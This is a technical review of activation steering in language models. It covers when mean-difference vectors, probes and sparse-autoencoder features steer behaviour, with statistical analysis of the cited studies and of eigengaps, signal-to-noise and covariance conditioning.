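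A layer can turn the difference by 32° by adding a perpendicular piece 63% as long as the difference. A smaller addition is enough if the layer also removes some of the old component. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds both addition and removal in Llama 3.1 70B. Through much of the first half of the network, the layers' outputs tend to erase what is in the residual stream. The stream also grows longer with depth, so later layers are less able to turn it. These measurements are of whole activations, and a layer might erase a great deal without affecting a particular concept.

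A low cosine between a concept's directions at two layers can mean that the layers in between removed the earlier direction or that they added larger components perpendicular to it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the earlier direction. Suppose the cosine is 0.06. If the layers only added perpendicular components, the old component is still there at full length, and the mean difference is about 17 times as long as before. A probe from the earlier layer could still separate the classes, provided that the variation among examples along its direction hasn't grown too. If the layers removed the old component, the probe would fail. The cosine can't distinguish these cases because it ignores length. To tell them apart, a researcher has to project the later activations onto the earlier direction and compare the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class.

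## Can eigengaps or class separation predict which concepts can be steered?

A direct test would compute an eigengap for each of many concepts and check whether concepts with larger gaps steer better. No published study appears to have done this. The Spectral Principal Path experiments measured singular gaps but not steering, and most studies that measure steering use mean differences, whose accuracy doesn't depend on an eigengap. The available evidence is therefore indirect and concerns other properties of the activations, some of which are mathematically related to a gap.

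*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) comes closest. It describes the spectra of paired differences for 21 combinations of model and target behaviour, using the effective rank

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total weight in a conceptor. If k directions have equal shares, the effective rank is k. In all 21 cases, the paired differences had a higher effective rank than the activations that showed the target behaviour. The paper presents this as a fact about the spectrum, not about how well the directions steer. Effective rank can't stand in for a gap in any case. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.87, and shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 2.83, but the gap between the two largest shares is zero in one case and 0.25 in the other.

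### Agreement among pairs is related to a gap

Several studies measure how well the paired differences agree in direction. To relate this to a gap, scale each of the N differences to length one, call the results u₁ to u_N, and make them the rows of a matrix U. Let A be the average cosine between two different rows. The leading singular value σ₁ is the greatest length that Uᵀ can give to a unit vector. Trying the unit vector whose entries all equal 1/√N gives

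σ₁² ≥ ‖Σ uᵢ‖² / N = 1 + (N − 1)A

The squared singular values add up to N, so the leading direction accounts for at least a share A of the total. High agreement therefore implies a large leading singular value. But the gap also depends on σ₂, and all we know about σ₂² is that it can't exceed N − σ₁². For large N, this leaves

(σ₁² − σ₂²) / N ≥ 2A − 1

which guarantees a gap only when A is above one half.

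The table shows what can happen below that level. The eigenvalues are those of UᵀU/N, m is the direction of the mean difference, and w is an unrelated direction along which the differences vary but average to zero.

| Composition of the differences | A | Two largest eigenvalues | Gap | Leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared part along m, the rest spread evenly over 300 directions | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.0025 | 0.2475 | m |
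| A shared part along m, equal variance along w, the rest spread over 300 directions | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | Undetermined |
| A shared part along m, all the rest along w | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 | w |
| Half the differences equal to v, half to −v | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | v |

The gap is widest in the last row, where the mean difference is zero and there is no steering vector. It is just as wide in the ideal case that Im and Li consider, where all the differences are identical and A is 1.

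A case like the last row could easily occur in multiple-choice data. If the desired answer is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, the contrast between the letters enters the differences with opposite signs in the two halves. It cancels in the mean but not in UᵀU, so it could create a wide gap and a leading eigenvector unrelated to the behaviour. Anyone who ran the missing study would have to check the direction of the leading eigenvector as well as the width of the gap.

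### Class separation in 38 data sets

The broadest correlational evidence comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai, who used 26 data sets on personality and attitudes, five on kinds of truth and seven on safety. They built each mean-difference vector from half of a data set and measured its steerability on the other half, at the layers of six models. They compared steerability with four measures:

- SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio defined earlier.
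- Mean alignment, the average cosine between each paired difference and the mean difference. It is roughly √A when the differences have similar lengths.
- Manifold capacity, which is 2 divided by the smallest number of random dimensions onto which one can project the two classes and still usually separate them with a linear boundary.
- Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the cloud of differences fills locally, based on the distances between neighbouring points.

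The table gives their Pearson correlations with steerability.

| Measure | Range over six models | Controlling for layer | Controlling for data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Controlling for the data set leaves only comparisons between layers, so the 0.74 means that SNR helps identify the layers at which a given concept steers well. Controlling for the layer leaves comparisons between data sets, and we need those to predict which concepts steer well. The rank correlation for SNR is 0.72 with the layer control and 0.56 with the data-set control.

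These numbers are less precise than they look. For Qwen 3 4B, the reported 95% interval for SNR is 0.78 to 0.83, about as wide as it would be if every data set at every layer were an independent observation. They aren't independent, because a data set's activations at layer 20 closely resemble those at layer 21. With only 38 independent observations, the interval around a correlation of 0.74 would run from about 0.55 to 0.86. That is still a substantial relationship, and SNR also correlated with steerability within each of the three families of data sets.

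Intrinsic dimension predicted steerability poorly. The correlation was mostly negative for the personality data sets and positive for the other two families. This doesn't count against an eigengap effect, because intrinsic dimension doesn't measure how the variance is divided among the dimensions, and two clouds of points that each fill five dimensions can have very different eigengaps.

### Why would SNR predict steerability?

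Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that SNR matters because it tracks how closely the estimated vector matches the concept's true direction, as it did in their synthetic data. In that data, it correlated only weakly (−0.33) with the number of active background features and not at all with how much the feature directions overlapped.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the results in real models. With 500 pairs, treated as independent examples, it would turn the vector by 60° or more only if the SNR were below about 0.0007. Even then, the vector's component along the true direction would keep its full expected length, because sampling noise only adds a perpendicular component. The noise might disturb the model's output, but it wouldn't weaken the push along the true direction.

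The length of the vector is a simpler explanation for part of the correlation. Steerability is the slope per multiple of the mean difference μ, so

steerability = ‖μ‖ × (slope per unit of length in the direction of μ)

SNR has ‖μ‖² in its numerator, so the two quantities share a factor. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested ‖μ‖² alone on the personality data sets. In the Qwen and Gemma models it correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72, against 0.58 to 0.81 for SNR. In the two Llama models its correlations were only −0.03 and 0.12, against 0.70 and 0.65 for SNR. Length therefore accounts for much of the relationship in some models but not in others. They didn't scale all the vectors to one length before measuring steerability, which would have separated the two factors.

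### Agreement and separation in Llama 2

Braun and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in 36 data sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Where the paired differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger average effects and pushed fewer samples the wrong way. The same was true where the two classes were well separated along the mean difference. For separation they used the discriminability index

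d′ = (distance between the projected class averages) / (typical standard deviation within a class)

Unlike SNR, d′ includes only the variance along the mean difference μ. A concept can therefore have a high d′ and a low SNR if the activations vary a lot in directions perpendicular to μ.

Braun's thesis allows a rough estimate of this agreement. He divided the length of each paired difference by the length of the mean difference. The ratio averaged about 2 for the most steerable data sets and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences in a data set are equally long, the ratio is 1 divided by their average cosine with the mean, so the average cosines are about 0.5 and below 0.25. The corresponding values of A are about 0.25 and below 0.06, which are too low to guarantee an eigengap.

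The same ratios confirm that sampling error isn't the main cause, since with 250 pairs, ratios of 2 and 4 imply errors of only about 6° and 14° respectively. But the ratios greatly affect the vector's length. If individual differences were equally long in both data sets, the vector from the less steerable one would be half as long and would shift activations half as far at the same steering strength. The more steerable data sets also had longer individual differences, which makes the gap in vector length larger.

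Vector length can't explain why steering moved about half the samples the wrong way in Braun's six least steerable data sets. Shortening a vector weakens its effect but doesn't reverse it, at least while the model responds roughly in proportion to the added vector. So the link between low agreement and wrong-way samples is better evidence about direction than the link between low agreement and average effect size. One plausible reading is that the pairs disagree because the model represents the behaviour differently in different questions, so that no fixed vector suits them all.

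Braun also measured separation along directions found by logistic regression and by linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that takes the within-class covariance into account. He reports that the classes overlapped little or not at all along these directions, even in the less steerable data sets. But he measured separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit the classifiers, and a linear boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labeled, so almost any data would give this result. The d′ values from discriminant analysis also did not correlate significantly with those along the mean difference. His conclusion that separation predicts steering regardless of the direction used to measure it is therefore too strong.

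### Free text gives weaker results

All of these correlations come from multiple-choice questions, where researchers recorded activations at an answer token and scored steering by the logits of the possible answers. If a vector contains a general preference for "Yes" over "No", that preference can raise both measured separation and measured steerability without affecting how the model writes. Bhattarai and Alhanai reduced this risk by assigning the answer letters at random, but they didn't test free text.

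Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether class separation predicts steering success and found no relationship. They built mean-difference vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, ranging from pirate personas to manipulation, and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each response showed the target trait. The separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a correlation like the one Bhattarai and Alhanai reported is very unlikely in this setting.

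This result contradicts the multiple-choice studies less than it seems to, because Bas and Novak measured both variables differently. They didn't divide the difference by the variance, so their measure is closer to SNR's numerator than to SNR. They also describe it both as a difference between activations and as a difference between trait scores. For the outcome, they used the level of the trait after steering rather than the change steering produced, so a behaviour the model already shows will score well even if the vector does nothing. The trait score also rose at low strengths and then fell as the text deteriorated. A longer vector reaches that decline at a lower strength, which could hide any benefit of a larger difference.

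In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the problem with length by searching for the best strength. They argue that many concepts look unsteerable only because researchers fixed the layer and strength in advance. For 20 concepts in three models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.3 70B, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, giving 500 differences at each layer. They computed the average pairwise cosine, A, from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Steering was more likely to work well at layers where A was high.

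To apply this, they ran an automatic search over layers and strengths, with a language model scoring each trial from 0 to 100. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found from 13.7 to 8.2, and changed the final score by only 0.16 points on average. Some of this reduction must come from having fewer layers to search. The main comparison was with a search over all layers, so it doesn't show how much better agreement is than a simple rule such as taking the middle 15. For 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, the restriction noticeably lowered the score, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these, agreement at the end of the prompt had little relation to agreement during the response, and the steering vectors were computed from response activations.

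Agreement was less useful for explaining why some concepts remained hard to steer at any layer. To explain this, Robertson and colleagues use granularity, which is the average cosine among differences that share a question divided by the average cosine among all differences. If the average cosine is 0.6 within each question but only 0.3 overall, the granularity is 2, which means the concept's direction changes from question to question. More examples would make the average direction more precise but wouldn't make it suit every question.

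On Gemma 3 27B, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score found. The paper reports a p-value of 0.000, which fits 60 observations, as if three searches for each of the 20 concepts counted as separate concepts. With 20 observations, the p-value would be about 0.04. The relationship may well be real, but it is moderate and much less certain than the reported p-value suggests. Granularity also rises automatically when overall agreement falls, so it may overlap with that simpler measure more than its separate name suggests.

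### Crowded features

Another approach is to steer with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a dictionary of many thousands. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and adding its direction to the activation steers the model. Training the autoencoder produces these directions, so there is no need to compute a mean difference for each concept.

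Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether features with many close neighbours are easier to steer. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. For each refusal-related feature, they looked for the smallest steering strength, up to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and the logarithm of that strength. A negative value means more crowded features tended to need less strength.

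| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
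| Qwen 3 8B, layer 18 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The second column is more reliable because it includes the features that never reached the threshold, which are the hardest cases. Including them more than halves the correlation at layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model. At layer 24, where steering often made the text incoherent, the correlation isn't significant. In Qwen the relationship reverses, and crowded features are more likely to fail altogether.

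Crowding separated easy features from hard ones moderately well (AUC 0.61 to 0.82) but couldn't predict the strength itself. A regression on crowding and two other measures explained at most 7% of the variance on held-out features. One of these measures, how often a feature is active together with others, had no reliable relationship with steering. Its one sizeable correlation in the Gemma models, 0.33, came from 59 of 75 features that never became active in the reference prompts. The keyword-based scorer also missed about 43% of refusals, which adds noise to every estimate.

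Perturbation theorems don't predict that features in a crowded dictionary will steer badly, as they might if crowding were a small eigengap, because dictionary directions aren't eigenvectors and don't have to be perpendicular. In Qwen, Khan and colleagues found that crowded features steered better. They attribute this to neighbouring features, since adding one feature also pushes activations in the directions of its neighbours. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the general refusal direction, against 0.038 for hard ones. This suggests a less general effect than crowding, because a feature surrounded by refusal features probably lies close to the refusal direction itself and may steer well for that reason. A test on a behaviour other than refusal, with each feature's own similarity to the target held constant, could distinguish the two explanations.

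### Predicting the outcome after a few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examine what happens inside the model once steering begins, rather than the training examples. They generated 1.4 million steered responses covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths in three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A judge model labelled each response as successful, under-steered (the concept was missing) or over-steered (the response no longer answered the prompt coherently).

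Mean-difference vectors succeeded in 16% to 22% of attempts, depending on the model. These rates include attempts where the steering was too weak or too strong, so they don't mean that four-fifths of the concepts can't be steered. Steering succeeded less often for surface features such as emojis or capital letters (9% to 12% of attempts) than for warnings, clarifying questions, topics and personas (20% to 30%).

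Fan and colleagues' predictor uses up to six generated tokens. They run the same tokens through the model with and without the steering vector, so any difference in activations comes from the vector. They then train a classifier on how that difference develops across layers and tokens. For mean-difference vectors, the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones.

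Much of this accuracy may come from recognising when a push is too weak or too strong, since the outcome depends heavily on strength. A score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that the classifier can rank new concepts by how steerable they are. The classifier also uses how the later layers respond to the vector, which no theorem about the matrix of examples covers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also uses information outside those theorems, in this case from the model's output space, and reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering effects in five models.

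### Changing the agreement on purpose

A correlation across concepts can't show that agreement among the training pairs or class separation causes steering to work. Braun suggests that these properties and successful steering could all result from the model having a consistent linear representation of the behaviour. He thinks a decisive experiment is currently infeasible because nobody can control that representation directly. But researchers can change how well the pairs agree while keeping the concept fixed, as his own comparison of prompt types did.

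The differences agreed much more closely when Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and left out the answer. In most data sets, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector. By the convergence formula, this implies a paired SNR of at least 0.9, compared with a minimum of about 0.04 with the original prompts. Yet the new vectors steered no more reliably. A likely reason is that every pair used the same two instructions, so every difference also reflected how their wording differed. Braun also tested all the vectors on questions in the original format, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the new prompts.

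Agreement can also fall without making the direction worse. Swapping labels, as in the corruption experiments by Anderson and colleagues, shortens the vector but barely changes its direction. Swapping 20% of the labels lowers a paired SNR of 0.33 to about 0.10, but a larger steering strength fully restores the original push.

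## Why can a direction that detects a concept fail to steer it?

A probe has to respond to its concept and cancel whatever else varies in the activations. For example, if one coordinate equals the concept plus sentence length and another equals sentence length alone, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. It gives the second coordinate a weight of −1 even though that coordinate contains nothing about the concept. This probe detects the concept perfectly, but adding its weights to an activation raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by the same amount, which also changes the model's record of sentence length. If length is unrelated to the concept, the mean difference lies along the first coordinate alone, 45° from the probe.

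In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trace this observation to a 2014 paper on brain imaging. In that field, a decoder can put a large weight on a channel that carries no signal. Brain researchers couldn't test those weights by adding them back to the brain, as researchers can with a language model.

### The best linear detector

Suppose the activations in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same within-class covariance Σ, and let μ be the difference between the class means. The logarithm of each class's density is −½(h − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) plus a constant, where m is the class mean. When we subtract one from the other, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancels and leaves μᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. The best detector therefore has the weights

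w = Σ⁻¹μ

Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant, and under these assumptions no other score has a higher AUC. When Σ is diagonal, the weight on each coordinate is the mean difference divided by the variance along that coordinate.

For example, let Σ = diag(9, 0.01) and μ = (1, 0.1). The classes differ ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, but the variance along the first is 900 times as large. The detector's weights are (0.11, 10), so it points almost entirely along the second axis and lies 84° from the mean difference. Its AUC is 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the mean difference. Sampling error does not contribute to this angle, because both vectors are computed from the exact Σ and μ.

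*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) treated detection and steering separately. Its "mass-mean" probe uses the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements as its direction, and corrects for the covariance only when classifying data whose covariance is known. The probe classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and its direction had more influence on the model's outputs than logistic regression's direction.

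### How inverting Σ amplifies errors

In practice, researchers must estimate both Σ and μ. The detector solves the linear system Σw = μ, and the condition number

κ = ‖Σ‖ ‖Σ⁻¹‖

limits how much errors grow in the solution. For a covariance matrix, κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Higham (1995) describes a condition number as the worst-case sensitivity to small perturbations.

Let the estimates be Σ + E and μ + e, and let ŵ be the detector computed from them. Subtracting the exact system from the estimated one gives Σ(ŵ − w) = e − Eŵ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ and bounding each term leads to the standard result

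‖ŵ − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ κ (‖E‖/‖Σ‖ + ‖e‖/‖μ‖) / (1 − κ‖E‖/‖Σ‖)

provided that κ‖E‖/‖Σ‖ is less than 1. The condition is there because a larger error could make the matrix singular, leaving it without an inverse. As *The condition number of linear systems* explains, the smallest relative change that can do this is 1/κ. The amplification can be enormous. In a numerical example from *Conditioning of linear systems*, random changes of size 10⁻¹⁰ to a system of six equations altered the solution by 0.13%.

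In the two-dimensional example, κ is 900. If we underestimate the second variance as 0.005 instead of 0.01, the error is only 0.06% of ‖Σ‖, but the detector's length doubles, which is the largest change the bound allows. But its direction turns by only a third of a degree, because nearly all of its weight was already on the second axis. So a large κ doesn't by itself mean the direction is unstable.

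The detector's direction becomes unstable when there are many low-variance axes. Suppose we add 100 more axes with variance 0.01 and no true difference between the classes, and we know Σ exactly but estimate μ from 200 examples per class. The errors along the new axes have a combined length of about 0.1, which turns the mean difference by 6°. Computing the detector divides these errors by their axes' variance of 0.01. This raises their combined length to 10, the same as the length of the error-free detector, so the detector turns by 45°.

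The usual remedy is a ridge term λ, which adds the same amount to every variance:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

This defines a family of directions that starts at the discriminant when λ = 0 and approaches the mean difference as λ grows. The table shows the family for the two-dimensional example. Its last column gives the component along μ of the vector we add, which has length one.

| Ridge term λ | Condition number | Angle from mean difference | AUC | Push along μ |
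|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 84° | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 451 | 83° | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 77° | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 39° | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5° | 0.59 | 1.00 |

A ridge term of 1 cuts the condition number to about 10 and the angle to 39°, but it also removes most of the detector's advantage. With the 100 extra axes, it reduces the error only from 45° to 35°, which is less than you would expect from the condition number. Reducing that error to 11° takes a ridge term of 10.

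Activation datasets usually have fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated Σ is singular, κ is infinite, and some ridge term is unavoidable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that as λ shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the part of μ perpendicular to all the variation within the training classes. In that limit, every training example in a class gets the same score, so the probe separates the training data perfectly, even if it does badly on new examples.

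### Accurate probes along inert directions

Emneby and colleagues tested what happens when researchers leave out the ridge term. They fitted probes by least squares, which predicts a number instead of a class. Along each principal axis of the activations, the fitted weight is

(covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Even an axis unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. That covariance shrinks in proportion to the axis's standard deviation, but the variance in the denominator shrinks faster. Without a ridge term, the noise in the weights is therefore largest along the axes where activations vary least.

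One of their tests used Llama 2 7B and 8,000 prompts about people born in the 20th century. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unregularised probe, the same as with no intervention. It fell to 7.1 with the best ridge term, and larger ridge terms made the intervention less effective. A direction trained to change the answer reached 6.4, and it lay 26° from the ridge probe but 85° from the unregularised one.

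This comparison exaggerates the failure of the unregularised probe. Activations vary so little along the probe's direction that swapping components between two people moved the activation only about 7% as far as the same swap along the ridge direction. A larger change might have had some effect.

Held-out data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. The other test used a small transformer that tracks the hidden state of a random process. Steering with the unregularised probe did almost nothing there, even though its held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's. When Emneby and colleagues fitted this probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, 92% of its squared weight lay on a single axis with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error.

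Different directions can also detect a concept with similar accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a logistic probe for truth had a training accuracy of 0.98 to 1.00 at every regularisation strength tried. The study left the probe out of its main analysis because the features the probe used depended on which strength was chosen, and that choice was arbitrary.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

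To avoid the problem of unequal pushes, Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that produced equal side effects. They measured each side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because raw variances differ by a factor of several hundred thousand between these models. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they steered the continuation of restaurant and shop reviews and compared the odds of positive and negative words.

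In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had λ near τ, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which is much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The table gives the steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect, with the predicted value in brackets.

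| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 (0.38) | 0.74 (0.74) | 1.00 (0.96) |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 (0.33) | 0.80 (0.79) | 1.12 (1.11) |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 (0.33) | 1.07 (0.53) | 1.03 (0.58) |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 (0.59) | 1.21 (0.93) | 1.29 (1.12) |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 (0.63) | 1.42 (1.03) | 1.51 (1.19) |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 (0.57) | 1.27 (0.83) | 1.16 (0.86) |

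The prediction is the cosine between the direction and μ, multiplied by how much harder one can push before reaching the side-effect limit. It assumes that only the component along μ changes the behaviour. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, this explains most of the probe's weakness. Elsewhere it underestimates the effect, so components perpendicular to μ must also steer. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the underestimate in Gemma to a large component of μ that is useless for both probing and steering but lowers every cosine with μ.

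They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference barely steered. Their rule allowed the two ranges to overlap, but in 55 cases they didn't. The pattern is consistent, although neighbouring layers aren't independent tests.

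The best steering direction was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the held-out data beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% on the other half. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When both used the steering prompt, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became much weaker, producing 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. Much of the advantage therefore came from computing the mean difference on different texts from the ones being steered.

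Matching the texts had the opposite effect for truthfulness in Gemma, where an intermediate direction now beat the mean difference by 87%. Most of that came from the mean difference getting worse, since its own effect fell by two-thirds. The main finding, that probing and steering favour different parts of the family, held in all six combinations with matched texts. (Sadeghi and Becker also carried both kinds of direction from one model to another.)

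Their probes come from a formula, whereas most researchers train theirs. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared trained logistic probes with mean differences in Llama 3.1 8B. They scaled each vector so that one unit of strength moved the average activation from one class to the other, measured along that vector. For deception and recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the property best in unfamiliar data, but the mean difference steered best. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the mean difference at a strength of 2 shifted the model's own yes-or-no judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between the classes, while the logistic probe at the same strength shifted it by 0.32 times that gap.

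The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where a mean difference taken at the last token was the best detector and a logistic probe that learned which tokens to attend to was the best steering vector. Bajwa and Poesio suggest this happened because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their final words. The mean difference they used for steering averaged over the whole reply, which diluted the signal, and they never steered with the last-token version. In the unfamiliar deception and high-stakes conversations, steering hardly changed what the model wrote, so the mean difference was better there only at shifting the model's judgement of a text.

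### Converting a probe into a push

Probe weights and activations also scale differently when we change units. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10, the first coordinate of the mean difference grows tenfold, but the discriminant's first weight shrinks to a tenth of its value. For this reason, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch" in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*.

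Their alternative, dual steering, works on the final activation, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Each possible token has an output vector, and the activation's dual coordinate is the average of these vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Dual steering adds the probe to that average and finds the activation that would produce the new average. Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, this one changes the predicted distribution least. In Gemma 3 4B, they used a probe for turning a verb into its third-person form. Adding the probe directly to the activation shifted probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

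The proof takes the probe as given, so the conversion can't correct a probe that has learned the wrong concept. The conversion can also be ill-conditioned. For a small step, it amounts to adding H⁻¹w, where H is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current prediction. If the model is nearly certain of the next token, H is close to zero in most directions, so its inverse magnifies any error in w.

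### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

How much the inversion matters depends on where μ lies relative to the axes of Σ. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report in *Concepts Whisper* that concept directions lie mostly along low-variance axes. They computed mean differences for 27 word-level contrasts, such as verb forms and translations, at the final layer of 17 models, and measured how much of each vector's squared length fell on the high-variance axes of the unembedding matrix, which contains every token's output vector. In all 17 models, the concept vectors had more of their squared length on low-variance axes than they would if it were distributed in proportion to each axis's variance.

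Random directions also lie toward the low-variance end, because a random vector spreads its length evenly over all the dimensions, while a few high-variance axes account for much of the total variance. Concept directions averaged −0.28 on the study's scale, where more negative means closer to the low-variance end, but this was only 0.08 lower than the average for matched random directions. Roughly 70% of the apparent effect therefore also appears in random directions. Concepts still lay closer to the low-variance end than random directions in 13 of the 17 models, all except two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE.

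The condition numbers of these matrices ranged from 2,600 to 280,000, even after adding a small ridge term. But the matrices describe the tokens' output vectors, not the variation among activations within a class, so these figures can't be used in the bound for a probe. They would matter for methods that rescale activations by the unembedding covariance. When Acharya and colleagues used such a rescaling to map concepts between languages, it worked no better than one with the same eigenvalues and random axes, so any measurable benefit came from damping the large variances rather than from the particular axes.

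If concepts also lie along low-variance axes of Σ, errors in μ harm a probe less than you would expect from κ, because inverting Σ magnifies the signal about as much as the noise. The worst case requires μ to lie along the highest-variance axis and its error along the lowest. Errors in Σ are as harmful as before, because the signal now depends on the smallest variances, where a small absolute error is a large relative one.

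Acharya and colleagues also split the concept vectors into high-variance and low-variance parts and steered with each. In four of five models, the high-variance part disturbed unrelated text more than the low-variance part at some usable strengths, and never significantly less. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, it raised perplexity (how poorly the model predicts a text) by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. They chose which strengths counted as usable after seeing the results, and they didn't test whether the low-variance part still steers towards the concept.

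### Removing a confound from the mean difference

A small independent study from 2026 gives a reason not to choose the mean difference by default. It tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in several model families by projecting them out of the activations. If the model relies on a direction, removing it should make the behaviour rarer. Directions that detected the behaviour well and steered it when added sometimes failed this test, and neither the mean difference nor logistic regression passed it in every case.

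The proposed explanation is that the mean difference can contain a confound, such as formality or length, that also varies a lot within each class. The study's diagnostic removes the leading within-class principal component from the activations, recomputes the mean difference and takes the cosine between the old and new vectors. A low cosine means that much of the original vector lay along that component. In one case with a low cosine, removing the original vector made refusals slightly more common, while removing the corrected vector made them clearly less common. When the cosine was high, the correction made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

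The evidence covers 22 combinations of model, behaviour and training stage. The threshold, a cosine of 0.80, comes from a gap in those same results, so its success in sorting them is weak evidence that it will work for new models or behaviours. The correction would also delete the concept if the leading within-class component is the concept itself, which can happen when examples express it to very different degrees.

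### When should one adjust for the covariance?

Dividing by the covariance should improve detection when variances differ greatly between directions, there are enough examples to estimate them, and new data vary in the same way as the training data. It should hurt detection when the smallest variances are mostly estimation error. A ridge term chosen on held-out examples guards against this.

The covariance matrix can't determine whether the mean difference or the detector will steer better. In the earlier example, Σ = diag(9, 0.01) and μ = (1, 0.1). If the model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, a push of length one along the mean difference moves that coordinate by 0.995, and one along the detector moves it by 0.01. If the first coordinate is instead a confound and the behaviour depends only on the second, the same pushes move the second coordinate by 0.10 and 1.00. Σ and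 μ are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. A push of length one along the direction computed with a ridge term of 1 moves the relevant coordinate by about 0.7 in either case.

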